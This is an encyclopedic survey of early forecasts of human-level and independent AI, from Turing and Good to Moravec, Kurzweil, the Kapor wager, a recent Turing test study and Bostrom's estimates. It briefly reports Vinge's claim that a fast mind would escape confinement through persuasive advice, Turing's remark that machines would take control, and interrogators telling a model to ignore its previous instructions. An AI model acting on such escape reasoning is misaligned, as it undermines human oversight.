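# Early predictions of human-level independent artificial agents in the twenty-first century, and the sceptics' replies

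## The prediction and its terms

Around the turn of the twenty-first century, a small group of writers predicted that machines as intelligent as people, acting on their own initiative, could appear within a few decades. The best known were the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. Critics replied that the forecasts had no sound basis, and could point to computer scientists who had promised much the same thing in the 1950s and 1960s. Some ethicists and roboticists thought it too early to discuss machines as moral agents at all. The Roboethics Roadmap, a research agenda from the mid-2000s, took this position.

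### Intelligence and independence

The prediction is that machines will match human intelligence and will also act as independent agents, starting things on their own instead of waiting for orders. Bostrom (2000), in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, made both claims. He argued that human-level machines might well appear within fifty years, and he warned against thinking of them as mere tools, because a machine with general-purpose intelligence could take initiative and make its own plans. He gave little argument for the step from general intelligence to initiative, which needs one because a machine could conceivably answer any question a scholar can and still do nothing until somebody asks. Some initiative is also possible with almost no intelligence, as in a robot vacuum cleaner that picks its own path around the furniture.

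Human-level machine intelligence, in this debate, means a machine that can do the range of intellectual work a person can do. A chess program that beats every living player does not qualify if it can only play chess. Forecasters set different thresholds, some choosing conversation and others paid work of every kind. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original texts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sensibly hedges by writing of human-level machine intelligence "or something like it".

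Superintelligence is Bostrom's term for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He expected it to follow soon after human-level intelligence, so he often discussed the two together. But a person can accept that machines will reach the human level and still doubt that they will go far beyond it.

A tool acts only when and as someone directs it, while an independent agent takes initiative and makes its own plans. Many machines fall between the two. Formosa and Ryan report in *Making Moral Machines* that computer scientists call a system autonomous if it can follow a complex algorithm in response to its surroundings without real-time human input. A self-driving car meets that standard, yet the passenger still chooses the destination. Bostrom had in mind a more independent machine, closer to an employee than to a vehicle. He suggested that economists might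 come to class such machines as labour rather than capital. He did not assume that they would be disobedient, and wrote that they might want only to serve if their makers could control their motivations.

### Moral agents

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for what it does. Independence alone does not make something a moral agent. A fox, for example, plans its own hunting, but nobody holds it morally responsible for killing hens.

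An artificial moral agent, or AMA, is an artificial system with some degree of moral reasoning. Machine ethics is the field that tries to build moral decision-making into machines. How much reasoning an AMA needs is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* distinguishes a demanding sense of the term, in which the machine has rights and responsibilities, from a modest one. The modest sense, which philosophers borrowed from software engineering, raises no questions of rights or responsibility.

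James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, classified ethical agents into four kinds in 2006. *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) restates them with examples. An ethical-impact agent is one whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Robot jockeys in Qatar qualify because they reduce the demand for slave boys to ride racing camels. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually of safety or security, built into its design. Moor's example is the cash machine, which must hand over the right amount of money and does so without any representation of honesty.

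An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about many kinds of situation and work out what to do when principles conflict. Moor had to take his example from fiction, the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before they act. Formosa and Ryan describe a crude version that engineers could probably build already, a car that, when a crash is unavoidable, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number on utilitarian grounds. A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult human, makes ethical judgements across a wide variety of situations, can often justify them, and has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about things).

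Some philosophers think Moor used the word "agent" too broadly. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that the weaker kinds are not agents at all. Formosa and Ryan have some sympathy with this view, at least for the weakest kind, which would include a kettle that scalds its owner. They therefore reserve the name AMA for explicit and full ethical agents. This fits the definition given here, which excludes a cash machine because it does no moral reasoning.

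Moor recommended explicit agents as the goal for research. He thought full ethical agents unlikely in the foreseeable future, if they were possible at all. A sceptic who calls artificial moral agents a remote prospect therefore disagrees with him only if the claim covers explicit agents as well as full ones.

### Dates, probabilities and possibilities

A timeline forecast is a claim about when some kind of AI will arrive. Forecasters may name a date, give a probability that it will arrive by a date, or argue only that it could arrive by then and that nobody is entitled to rule it out. Bostrom made the third kind of claim in a 2000 paper, concluding that there was no warrant for dismissing the possibility of machines with greater-than-human intelligence within fifty years.

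These claims can fail in different ways. A forecaster who says an event will happen by 1978 is wrong if the year ends without it. A forecast of "60 per cent by 1978" may have been reasonable even if the event does not happen by then, and only a long run of such forecasts shows whether the forecaster's percentages are reliable. A claim that the event is possible by 1978 is not refuted when the deadline passes. A critic has to find an obstacle or show that the chance is too small to matter.

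Much of the argument about AI forecasts has gone wrong by confusing what could happen with what will happen. Critics read "could happen by 2050" as "will happen by 2050" and reply with a list of missed dates. Missed dates are good evidence about the forecasters' judgement but rather poor evidence about what is possible. Enthusiasts, meanwhile, can retreat to claiming only that something is possible whenever a date passes. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, made a similar complaint in 1961 after hearing two leading AI researchers at a panel discussion. He said there was a tendency to talk about future things that nobody can prove will not happen, and he wanted to know how long he would have to wait.

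Vagueness about the date can have the same effect. By the late 1970s John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, was telling reporters that success might take anywhere from five to 500 years, a range so wide that the forecast would be hard to prove wrong.

### The promises of 1950 to 1970

The British mathematician Alan Turing made the earliest of the famous predictions and one of the most exact. Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with an "imitation game", in which an interrogator questions a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. He believed that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of 10⁹ bits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. That capacity, about 125 megabytes, was some 6,000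 times that of the Manchester computer of his day. He added that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

Turing dated his predictions about conversation and habits of speech, but he gave no date for machine independence, although he had considered it. He listed having initiative and telling right from wrong among the things people said a machine could never do, and he remarked that they usually offered no support for this claim. A year later, in a passage that Muehlhauser (2012) reproduces in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he wrote that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers and that at some stage we should expect them to take control. In 2000, when the fifty years Turing had allowed were up, Bostrom wrote that nothing yet even resembled an intelligent machine.

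In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which most writers date to 1965, the mathematician and cryptographer I. J. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

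That is a cautious prediction, stated as a probability by a date. Good was bolder at other times, as Muehlhauser's collection of his statements shows. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain, if it came within a century at all, would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which puts it between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978 for an explosive development in science led by machines. By 1970 he expected the ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. These statements predict somewhat different things, but the central date became fifteen years later between 1959 and 1970.

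Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the first AI researchers, predicted that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Sceptics quote this prediction more than any other. It appears in *The shape of automation for men and management* (Simon, 1965), though Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, so the deadline was either 1980 or 1985. Simon had already said in 1957 that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

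Muehlhauser argues that readers have made too much of the line about work. In the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment, dealing with customers face to face and some kinds of unstructured problem solving, so it is not clear that he was predicting human-level intelligence. This defence is only partly right, because comparative advantage depends on relative cost, and people can keep it in some jobs even when machines can do all of them. Simon's economic forecast was milder than the quotation suggests, but his technological forecast, that machines would be able to do any work, was wrong. Lists of failed predictions such as *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* print the line without this context.

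Marvin Minsky, who worked on AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". By 1967 he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. That puts the forecast's deadline in the 1990s. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away. Minsky denied having said it, and other researchers accused the journalist of inventing quotations, so this account does not rely on it.

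The optimists wrote the predictions that people remembered, but they did not speak for everyone. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected adult human-level intelligence within twenty years and 42 per cent thought it would take more than fifty.

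### The Lighthill report and the AI winters

Governments had begun to lose patience by then. In 1966 an American advisory committee reported that no machine could translate general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of one, and the US government cancelled its funding for machine translation. The better-known setback came in Britain, where the head of the Science Research Council, the main public funder of British university research, asked James Lighthill for an independent view of AI. Lighthill was a distinguished expert on fluid dynamics with no background in AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, he described his survey as a lay person's impression after two months of reading and talking to researchers. The council published it in 1973 with replies from people closer to the field.

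Lighthill sorted the research into advanced automation (category A), computer studies of the brain and nervous system (category C), and the attempt to bridge the two by building robots and general problem solvers (category B). He had some respect for A and C but judged B a failure. According to Wikipedia's article *Lighthill report*, his main technical reason was the combinatorial explosion. The number of possibilities a general program must search multiplies with each added step, so methods that work on toy problems become too slow to use on real ones. He also predicted that researchers would abandon category B within 25 years. That period ended in 1998, and Moravec, a working roboticist, was then publishing estimates of when computers would match the human brain.

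Based on the report, the British government ended support for AI research in all but two universities. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA cut its AI funding at about the same time. Historians usually call this the first AI winter, though they disagree about how severe it was. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, counts roughly 1975 to 1985 as boom years, because industry and government were paying for "expert systems", programs that apply specialists' rules to one narrow task. The phrase "AI winter" dates from that boom. Drew McDermott used it in 1984, at a panel where senior researchers warned colleagues that inflated expectations would end in disaster a second time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the period from about 1975 to 1995 as a single winter, during which the name "AI" had such a bad reputation that people often described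 their work as machine learning or language processing instead.

The old promises made researchers careful. According to Muehlhauser, a search found only three published individual forecasts of human-level machine intelligence from between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three projected the growth of computing power to the point where it would equal an estimate of the human brain's.

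### Moore's law

The predictions relied on the growth known as Moore's law, after Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel. The law originally described growth in the number of transistors that manufacturers can fit on a chip. Computing speed rose at nearly the same rate, and writers on AI generally use the name for the regular doubling of computing power. Their estimates of the doubling time range from one to two years.

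If computing power doubles every *T* years, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*T*) in *t* years. The doubling time matters a great deal. Over a decade, power grows 32-fold if it doubles every two years, about a hundredfold if it doubles every eighteen months, and about a thousandfold if it doubles every year. The size of the target matters less than one might expect, because a thousandfold increase takes only ten doublings. A forecaster who underestimates the brain's computing power by a factor of a thousand is therefore wrong by twenty years if the doubling time is two years, and by ten if it is one year.

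Moore's law is an observed regularity and could stop at any time, as Bostrom acknowledged. He thought it reasonable to expect the trend to continue because it had already survived the change from relays to vacuum tubes, then to transistors and integrated circuits, and because chip makers planned their products around it. But Moore's law covers only hardware, so using it to predict when human-level intelligence will arrive requires a separate argument that the software will be ready too.

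## Forecasts with dates: Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil

Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil each gave dates for their forecasts and explained how they had reached them. All three started from the growth of computing power and asked when computers would match the brain. They agreed much less about where the software would come from.

### Vinge's window

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create greater-than-human intelligence. Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity because he thought existing models of the future would fail at that point, as superhuman minds went on to create even more intelligent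 ones.

Vinge named four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build a superhumanly intelligent computer, or a large computer network might "wake up" together with its users. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. He thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than building a mind from scratch, because the hardest design problems are already solved in people.

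Having several routes makes the forecast more likely to come true but harder to check. Vinge remarked that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test of the time. On a generous reading, the third route was therefore nearly complete in 1993, and he gave no way to decide when a user has become superhuman.

Vinge had no doubt that such machines would be independent. He wrote that a machine of the kind I. J. Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also did not expect confinement to work, because a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would have plenty of time to devise helpful advice that would also set it free.

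Vinge based his dates largely on the trend in hardware, and he admitted how little anyone knew about the computing power required. At a 1992 workshop held by Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is almost exactly Vinge's window. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, the first gap closes in fifteen years and the second in fifty.

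Vinge conceded that the Singularity might never come if the second minority was right. He also explained, more plainly than most forecasters in this debate, how readers could recognise that his prediction had failed. Hardware growth would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex chips, and the machines would be very powerful but would never wake up.

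### From the retina to the brain

Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina. Scientists understand fairly well what this nerve tissue does, and roboticists had written programs that do something similar with video images. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998), a preview of his book *Robot*, sets out the calculation.

The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each reports on differences of light in one small patch of the image, which amounts to detecting an edge or a movement. The retina therefore makes about a million detections per image, and it handles about ten images a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for one detection. Matching the retina then takes

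100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10⁹ operations per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second), the unit Moravec used. The human brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying by that ratio gives 10¹⁴ operations per second for the whole brain.

The weak step is the multiplication by size. It assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina does, and nobody knew whether that was so. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec had instead scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. With the round numbers in the 1998 chapter, 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, scaling by neuron count would give only 10¹², a hundredth of the estimate based on volume.

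The total works out at 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which Moravec admitted was probably too few to simulate one. He assumed efficient programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does together, without modelling each one. A machine that had to copy neurons one by one would need much more computing power. He also checked his estimate against memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) stores about one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte for each MIPS. Ordinary computers had kept to about that ratio throughout their history, but the agreement depends on a guess about how much a synapse stores.

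Moravec turned the figure into a date by estimating when that much computing power would become cheap. The best supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his target, but he did not expect anyone to use them for AI. He thought nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to make one artificial human "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available".

His earlier forecasts had made other assumptions about money, as Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recounts with some candour.

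| When he made the estimate | Brain's power (ops) | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | Late 1990s |
| Mid-1980s, for *Mind Children* | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s, for *Robot* | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

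Between the first row and the last, the target rose a hundredfold and the predicted date became more than forty years later. Much of the delay comes from the change of machine. The first two dates depended on a crash programme that nobody paid for. In 1978, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec still expected human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". The later dates held fairly steady, even though he had made the target ten times larger and the computer ten times cheaper, because the cost of computing fell faster in the 1990s than he had expected.

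Moravec rated animals on the same scale. In 2004 Seegrid was building self-navigating vehicles that ran on about a billion operations per second, which by his numbers gave them the brainpower of a guppy. *Robot* describes a sequence of robot generations that ends at the human level. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) used Moravec's figure for the brain as one of the estimates behind its own forecast.

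### Accelerating returns

In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and he still gave that date in 2026. In *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026), published by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, he recalls that Stanford held a conference of 1,000 people in response to his prediction, and that they thought it would happen but take a hundred years. According to La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos*, he now thinks 2029 may have been conservative.

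Kurzweil also expects artificial general intelligence, by which he means a computer that can do any job a person can, only better and faster. He puts the singularity in 2045, sixteen years after he expects a machine to pass the Turing test. By then, he predicts, people will have merged with their machines and multiplied their intelligence a millionfold. Vinge, in contrast, used "singularity" for an event he expected as soon as machines passed the human level.

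Both dates rest on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Moore's law has a fixed doubling time, but Kurzweil claims that the doubling time gets shorter. In *By 2029 no computer* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), where the two men took opposite sides of a bet, he argued that each computing technology improves exponentially and then flattens out, and that researchers put more effort into finding a successor as it nears its limit. He counted integrated circuits as the fifth such technology, starting from electromechanical calculators. He expected them to reach their limit within about fifteen years and three-dimensional chips to replace them.

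This is a stronger claim than Moore's law and has less evidence to support it. Four successful handovers are decent grounds for expecting a fifth, but they do not guarantee one.

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 operations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. He expected conventional chips to reach that before 2020. His figure is 200 times the higher of Moravec's two published figures, a difference of fewer than eight doublings. He added that once researchers understand how a brain region works, they can reproduce it with about a thousandth of the computing its neurons could theoretically perform. That would reduce the requirement to 2 × 10¹³, which is between Moravec's two figures.

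### Where the software would come from

John McCarthy, who supervised Moravec in the 1970s, disagreed with this way of forecasting. He held that existing computers were already powerful enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, which he joked would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. If he was right, no one could predict the date of human-level AI from hardware trends.

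Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that AI machines tend to improve at the same pace as the computers available to researchers. His main example was his own field, robotics. Roboticists' computers had stayed at about 1 MIPS for decades. They began to improve around 1990 and reached 100 MIPS by the middle of the decade, and robots started to manage tasks like driving long distances at speed. The example covers a short period in one field, although Moravec had observed it first-hand.

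He also expected the programs to learn most of what they knew. Factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as any that fit in a robot, would work through large sets of examples under human supervision and reduce the results to settings that the factory would copy into every robot. This was a remarkably good description, for 1998, of how companies now train AI models.

Kurzweil agreed that software was the harder half of the problem, and he proposed to solve it by copying the brain's methods. In 2002 he wrote that scientists had already reverse-engineered about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and he expected scanners the size of blood cells to supply the remaining detail within 20 to 25 years. By 2005, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he was claiming that brain-scanning resolution doubled every year and that models of the brain followed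 closely behind. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen later attacked this step in particular. A machine built on the brain's principles would still need an education, which Kurzweil thought it could get quickly by reading all of human literature and millions of websites.

Both men cited the genome as support. It holds far too little information to specify the brain's wiring, so most of the detail must come from growth and experience. Kurzweil estimated the useful part at 23 million bytes, smaller than Microsoft Word. A designer would therefore need to get only a fairly simple starting structure right and could leave the rest to learning.

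Vinge offered no method. He thought that writing the software would probably be tricky, with many false starts, so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. This is the most cautious of the three positions, and it fits awkwardly with his own dates. If computers might not match the brain until 2032, and the software comes later still, 2030 is early for the end of his window.

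### The wager with Kapor

Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, did not believe that a machine could learn to pass for human by reading. He argued that people learn mainly through experience, and that most of what they know about bodies, places and feelings never gets written down. A computer that had scanned a library would know a great deal, but "a smart judge bent on exposing it" would still catch it by asking about human experience. In 2002 he and Kurzweil bet $20,000, payable to the winner's chosen charity, on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

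Turing had left most of the details of his test open, so *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out rules for the two men's bet. A committee of three, with one member for each side and one from the middle ground, picks three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges do not know. Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text message for two hours each, making 24 hours of interviews in all. The computer and the foils may invent their life stories.

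The computer must then pass two tests. First, at least two of the three judges must declare it human. Second, each judge ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat those of at least two of the three human foils. Each session consists of at least three such trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer must win.

Kurzweil has been strict about what counts as passing the Turing test. In 2014 contest organisers announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed, which would have helped his side. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he posted a transcript to show how poor the chatbot was and said he expected a long period of dubious claims.

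### The test in short form

Two cognitive scientists, Jones and Bergen, made a much better claim in 2025, with results they later published in a journal as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). They used Turing's original arrangement, in which the interrogator questions a person and a machine together, here by text message for up to five minutes. The participants were 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research. They played 1,023 games in total, with a median length of eight messages.

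The experimenters told two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, to play a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. Interrogators then picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of games and Llama in 56 per cent. Without the instructions, the figures were 36 and 38 per cent. Interrogators picked ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot included as a check, in 23 per cent of games, slightly more often than GPT-4o.

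Turing predicted that by 2000 a machine would fool the interrogator at least 30 per cent of the time after five minutes. GPT-4.5 and Llama both exceeded that rate about 25 years after his date, even without being assigned a persona. ELIZA reached 27 per cent among the Prolific participants, which suggests that Turing's threshold was rather low.

Jones and Bergen set a higher threshold, counting a model as passing if its score was not significantly below 50 per cent, the result of pure guessing. GPT-4.5 passed easily, because interrogators chose it significantly more often than the real person. Llama's pass is less secure, because it won only 49 of 108 games among the students and passed because a shortfall of that size could be chance. This rule makes a smaller experiment easier to pass, since chance can explain a larger shortfall when there are fewer games.

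The experimenters then ran a longer version with 205 Prolific participants and fifteen-minute games. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. UC San Diego's announcement, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, describes models passing as human in these conversations too.

None of this settles the wager. The interrogators had fifteen minutes, split between two conversations, whereas the wager's judges would have two hours with each candidate. They compared the machine with one person instead of three, and they gave no separate verdict on whether each candidate was human. They were also students and paid volunteers, whereas the wager's committee would presumably choose competent judges. In 61 per cent of games the interrogator made small talk. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or told the machine to ignore its previous instructions, and a determined judge with two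 hours would surely try both. However, interrogators who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were not consistently better at identifying the machine.

The results are awkward for both bettors. Kapor had expected questions about human experience to expose the machine, but they were among the least effective that interrogators asked. Jones and Bergen suggest that this is because the models' training text contains so much about what it feels like to be in love or to have the wind on one's face. Much of what Kapor thought nobody wrote down has been written down, or at least enough of it for a five-minute conversation. Kurzweil had maintained that no set of tricks would get a machine through a properly designed test without fully human intelligence. Yet a paragraph of instructions on how to act the part doubled GPT-4.5's score, and Bergen says that the models won by making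 humanlike mistakes and hardly needed the mathematical and logical ability that he thinks Turing had in mind. Kurzweil can fairly reply that a five-minute chat is not a properly designed test, which is why he and Kapor agreed on two hours.

The bet remains open until the end of 2029. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the question to users of the forecasting site Metaculus, who have given Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning. Any committee member who raises the money may call a session before the deadline, but nobody seems to have done so yet.

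## Bostrom's case for human-level machines within decades

Kurzweil was confident enough of his date to bet on it. Bostrom used much of the same evidence about brains and computers to make a more guarded claim, which readers have often mistaken for a predicted date. He drafted *How Long Before Superintelligence?* in 1997, while a philosopher at the London School of Economics, and published it in a journal the following year. Its abstract offers to outline "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would exist within the first third of the twenty-first century. Bostrom argued that computers would soon match the brain's raw power and that neuroscience would show programmers how to use it.

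### Two estimates of the brain

Bostrom gave two figures for the brain's computing power, one about a thousand times the other. He got the higher one by counting signals. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, and each has about 5,000 synapses. Signals cross a synapse about 100 times a second on average, and each signal carries, "say, 5 bits". Multiplying these gives

10¹¹ × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷,

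which Bostrom writes as 10¹⁷ operations per second (ops). The last step is loose, because he counts each bit as one operation without explaining why.

He admitted that people could quibble with the estimate. Neurons respond to the exact timing of the signals they receive, and a simulation that tracked time to the nearest millisecond, instead of the nearest ten milliseconds, would need ten times the computing power. He kept the figure because he thought his other numbers were too high. A tenfold error would move his date by only three to five years.

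Bostrom thought the true value could not be much higher than 10¹⁷ but might be much lower. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise, so much of the brain's activity seems to be redundant. For the lower estimate he used Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ ops, which was derived from the retina. He argued that the cortex is probably at least as wasteful as the retina, since the retina's task of detecting edges is simpler than thinking and evolution has presumably optimised it better. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the two tissues differ only in how much they waste, when a neuron in the cortex might also do more useful work than one in the retina.

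Bostrom acknowledged that the lower estimate relies on Moravec's efficient shortcuts for whole groups of neurons, which programmers may not discover until they have built a whole working brain without them. The first human-level machine would then need closer to 10¹⁷ ops, and more efficient versions would come later.

Bostrom expected a simulation of individual neurons to run short of processing speed before memory, because each synapse passes about 100 signals a second. His figures for memory were much the same as Moravec's. He also assumed that the brain does not depend on quantum effects, although the physicist Roger Penrose and others had suggested it might.

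### From operations to dates

The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Bostrom assumed that computing power usually doubled every eighteen months and had most recently doubled every twelve. The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target speed to the starting speed.

| Target (ops) | Doublings needed | Date if power doubles every 12 months | Date if it doubles every 18 months | Dates Bostrom gave |
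|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 | 2004 to 2008 |
| 10¹⁷ | 16.0 | 2014 | 2022 | 2015 to 2024 |
| 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 17.3 | 2015 | 2024 | (the same estimate before rounding) |

His dates for the lower estimate are right to within a year. For the upper estimate, the rounded figure gives dates one and two years earlier than his, but the unrounded product, 2.5 × 10¹⁷, gives his dates of 2015 and 2024 exactly. He evidently calculated with the unrounded product and rounded it only in the text.

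Bostrom's hardware dates apply to the best supercomputer in the world, which AI researchers were unlikely to have. The American government had ordered a $94 million machine to help look after its nuclear weapons, and even that would only double the existing record. Bostrom therefore allowed up to ten more years before people working on general AI could use a powerful enough machine. Adding ten years to the latest of his dates gives 2034, almost exactly the end of the century's first third. This may be why he used that phrase, though he did not explain it.

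Bostrom thought Moore's law had little predictive power more than fifteen years ahead, which in 1997 meant beyond 2012. Both of his dates for the upper estimate are later than that, so by his own rule he could not use Moore's law to support them.

Bostrom said that to go further, forecasters would have to ask what was physically possible. He expected the silicon technology of the day to reach its limit in about 2007, and he listed several ways past it, such as etching finer circuits with X-rays, stacking chips in layers and switching to new materials. Computers could also run many moderately fast processors in parallel, which suits a simulation of the brain. These were good reasons to think that growth could continue, but, as Bostrom acknowledged, knowing what is feasible does not establish when it will happen. He still concluded that hardware equal to the brain would "likely" exist by 2025.

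### Software that learns like a child

Bostrom's preferred route to a human-level mind was to copy the way the brain learns. Engineers would give a machine the brain's learning rules and a suitable initial structure, connect it to cameras, microphones and robot limbs, and let it learn from adults as a child does. He did not expect anyone to write such a mind by hand. The best-known attempt to do so was CYC, a database of common knowledge whose staff had spent more than a decade typing in facts and rules of thumb, and he doubted it would convert many sceptics.

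Cameras and microphones already existed. In an early draft of the paper, Bostrom (1997) added that people born blind or deaf can still develop normal intelligence, so a machine would not need every human sense.

Bostrom was less sure about the learning rules. One candidate was backpropagation, in which a program compares a network's output with the correct answer and adjusts each connection to reduce the error. He considered it unrealistic as a model of the brain and thought it worked well only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons. The other candidate, Hebbian learning, strengthens the connection between neurons that are active together and needs no correct answers. In the draft he called it "perfectly scaleable", but in the published version he wrote only that it might scale better than backpropagation and would at least need help from some form of learning by reward. He guessed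 that the brain used as few as two or three learning rules and that scientists were close to knowing them.

Bostrom was wrong to favour another learning method over backpropagation. Backpropagation scaled far better than he expected, and companies now use it to train networks with many billions of connections. The error weakens the details of his argument more than its conclusion, because backpropagation works without copying the brain, so AI did not have to wait for one of the discoveries he thought it needed.

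Bostrom considered the initial structure a more serious problem. If evolution had wired each human ability separately into the brain, engineers might have to copy a hopeless amount of detail. He thought this unlikely, mainly because the cortex is so adaptable. When experimenters rerouted visual signals to the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, that area became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. Young brains can often recover from quite large injuries as other areas take over. There are exceptions, such as the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories of events and facts, but Bostrom pointed out that most high-level thinking takes place in the cortex.

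The cortex also looks much the same across its areas, and even across species. Humans outstripped the other apes so quickly, in evolutionary terms, that human genes cannot have gained much detailed content in that time.

Whales and dolphins are a problem for this argument because they have larger cortices than people but no abstract language. Bostrom replied that the difference might be quite simple, perhaps that dolphins lack an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships. That is possible, but nobody knew what the difference was, so it was hard to predict how long finding it would take.

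He nevertheless offered a "wild guess" that in about fifteen years, or by 2012, neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough for programmers to use them. He did not mean a complete understanding of the brain. He pointed out that computational neuroscience had hardly existed in 1982 and that its instruments were improving quickly. This shows that the field was moving fast, but estimating when it would succeed also required knowing how much work remained.

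The guess also fits badly with another passage in the paper, where Bostrom wrote that the knowledge needed for the lower hardware estimate might be available by 2004 to 2008 and referred the reader to the same argument that ends in 2012. In 2014, two years after the guessed date, his *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* still described the necessary principles as something researchers might be able to glean.

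In his conclusion, Bostrom called it "likely" that the hardware would arrive on time, but only "not implausible" that the software would.

### Why earlier failures did not count

Writing in 1998, Bostrom had to account for AI's failures in the 1970s and 1980s. He thought they showed that AI was harder than its pioneers had supposed, but not that it was impossible. He argued that the pioneers could not have succeeded because their computers ran at about 10⁶ ops, roughly the power of an insect's brain and a hundred million times less than his lower estimate for a human brain.

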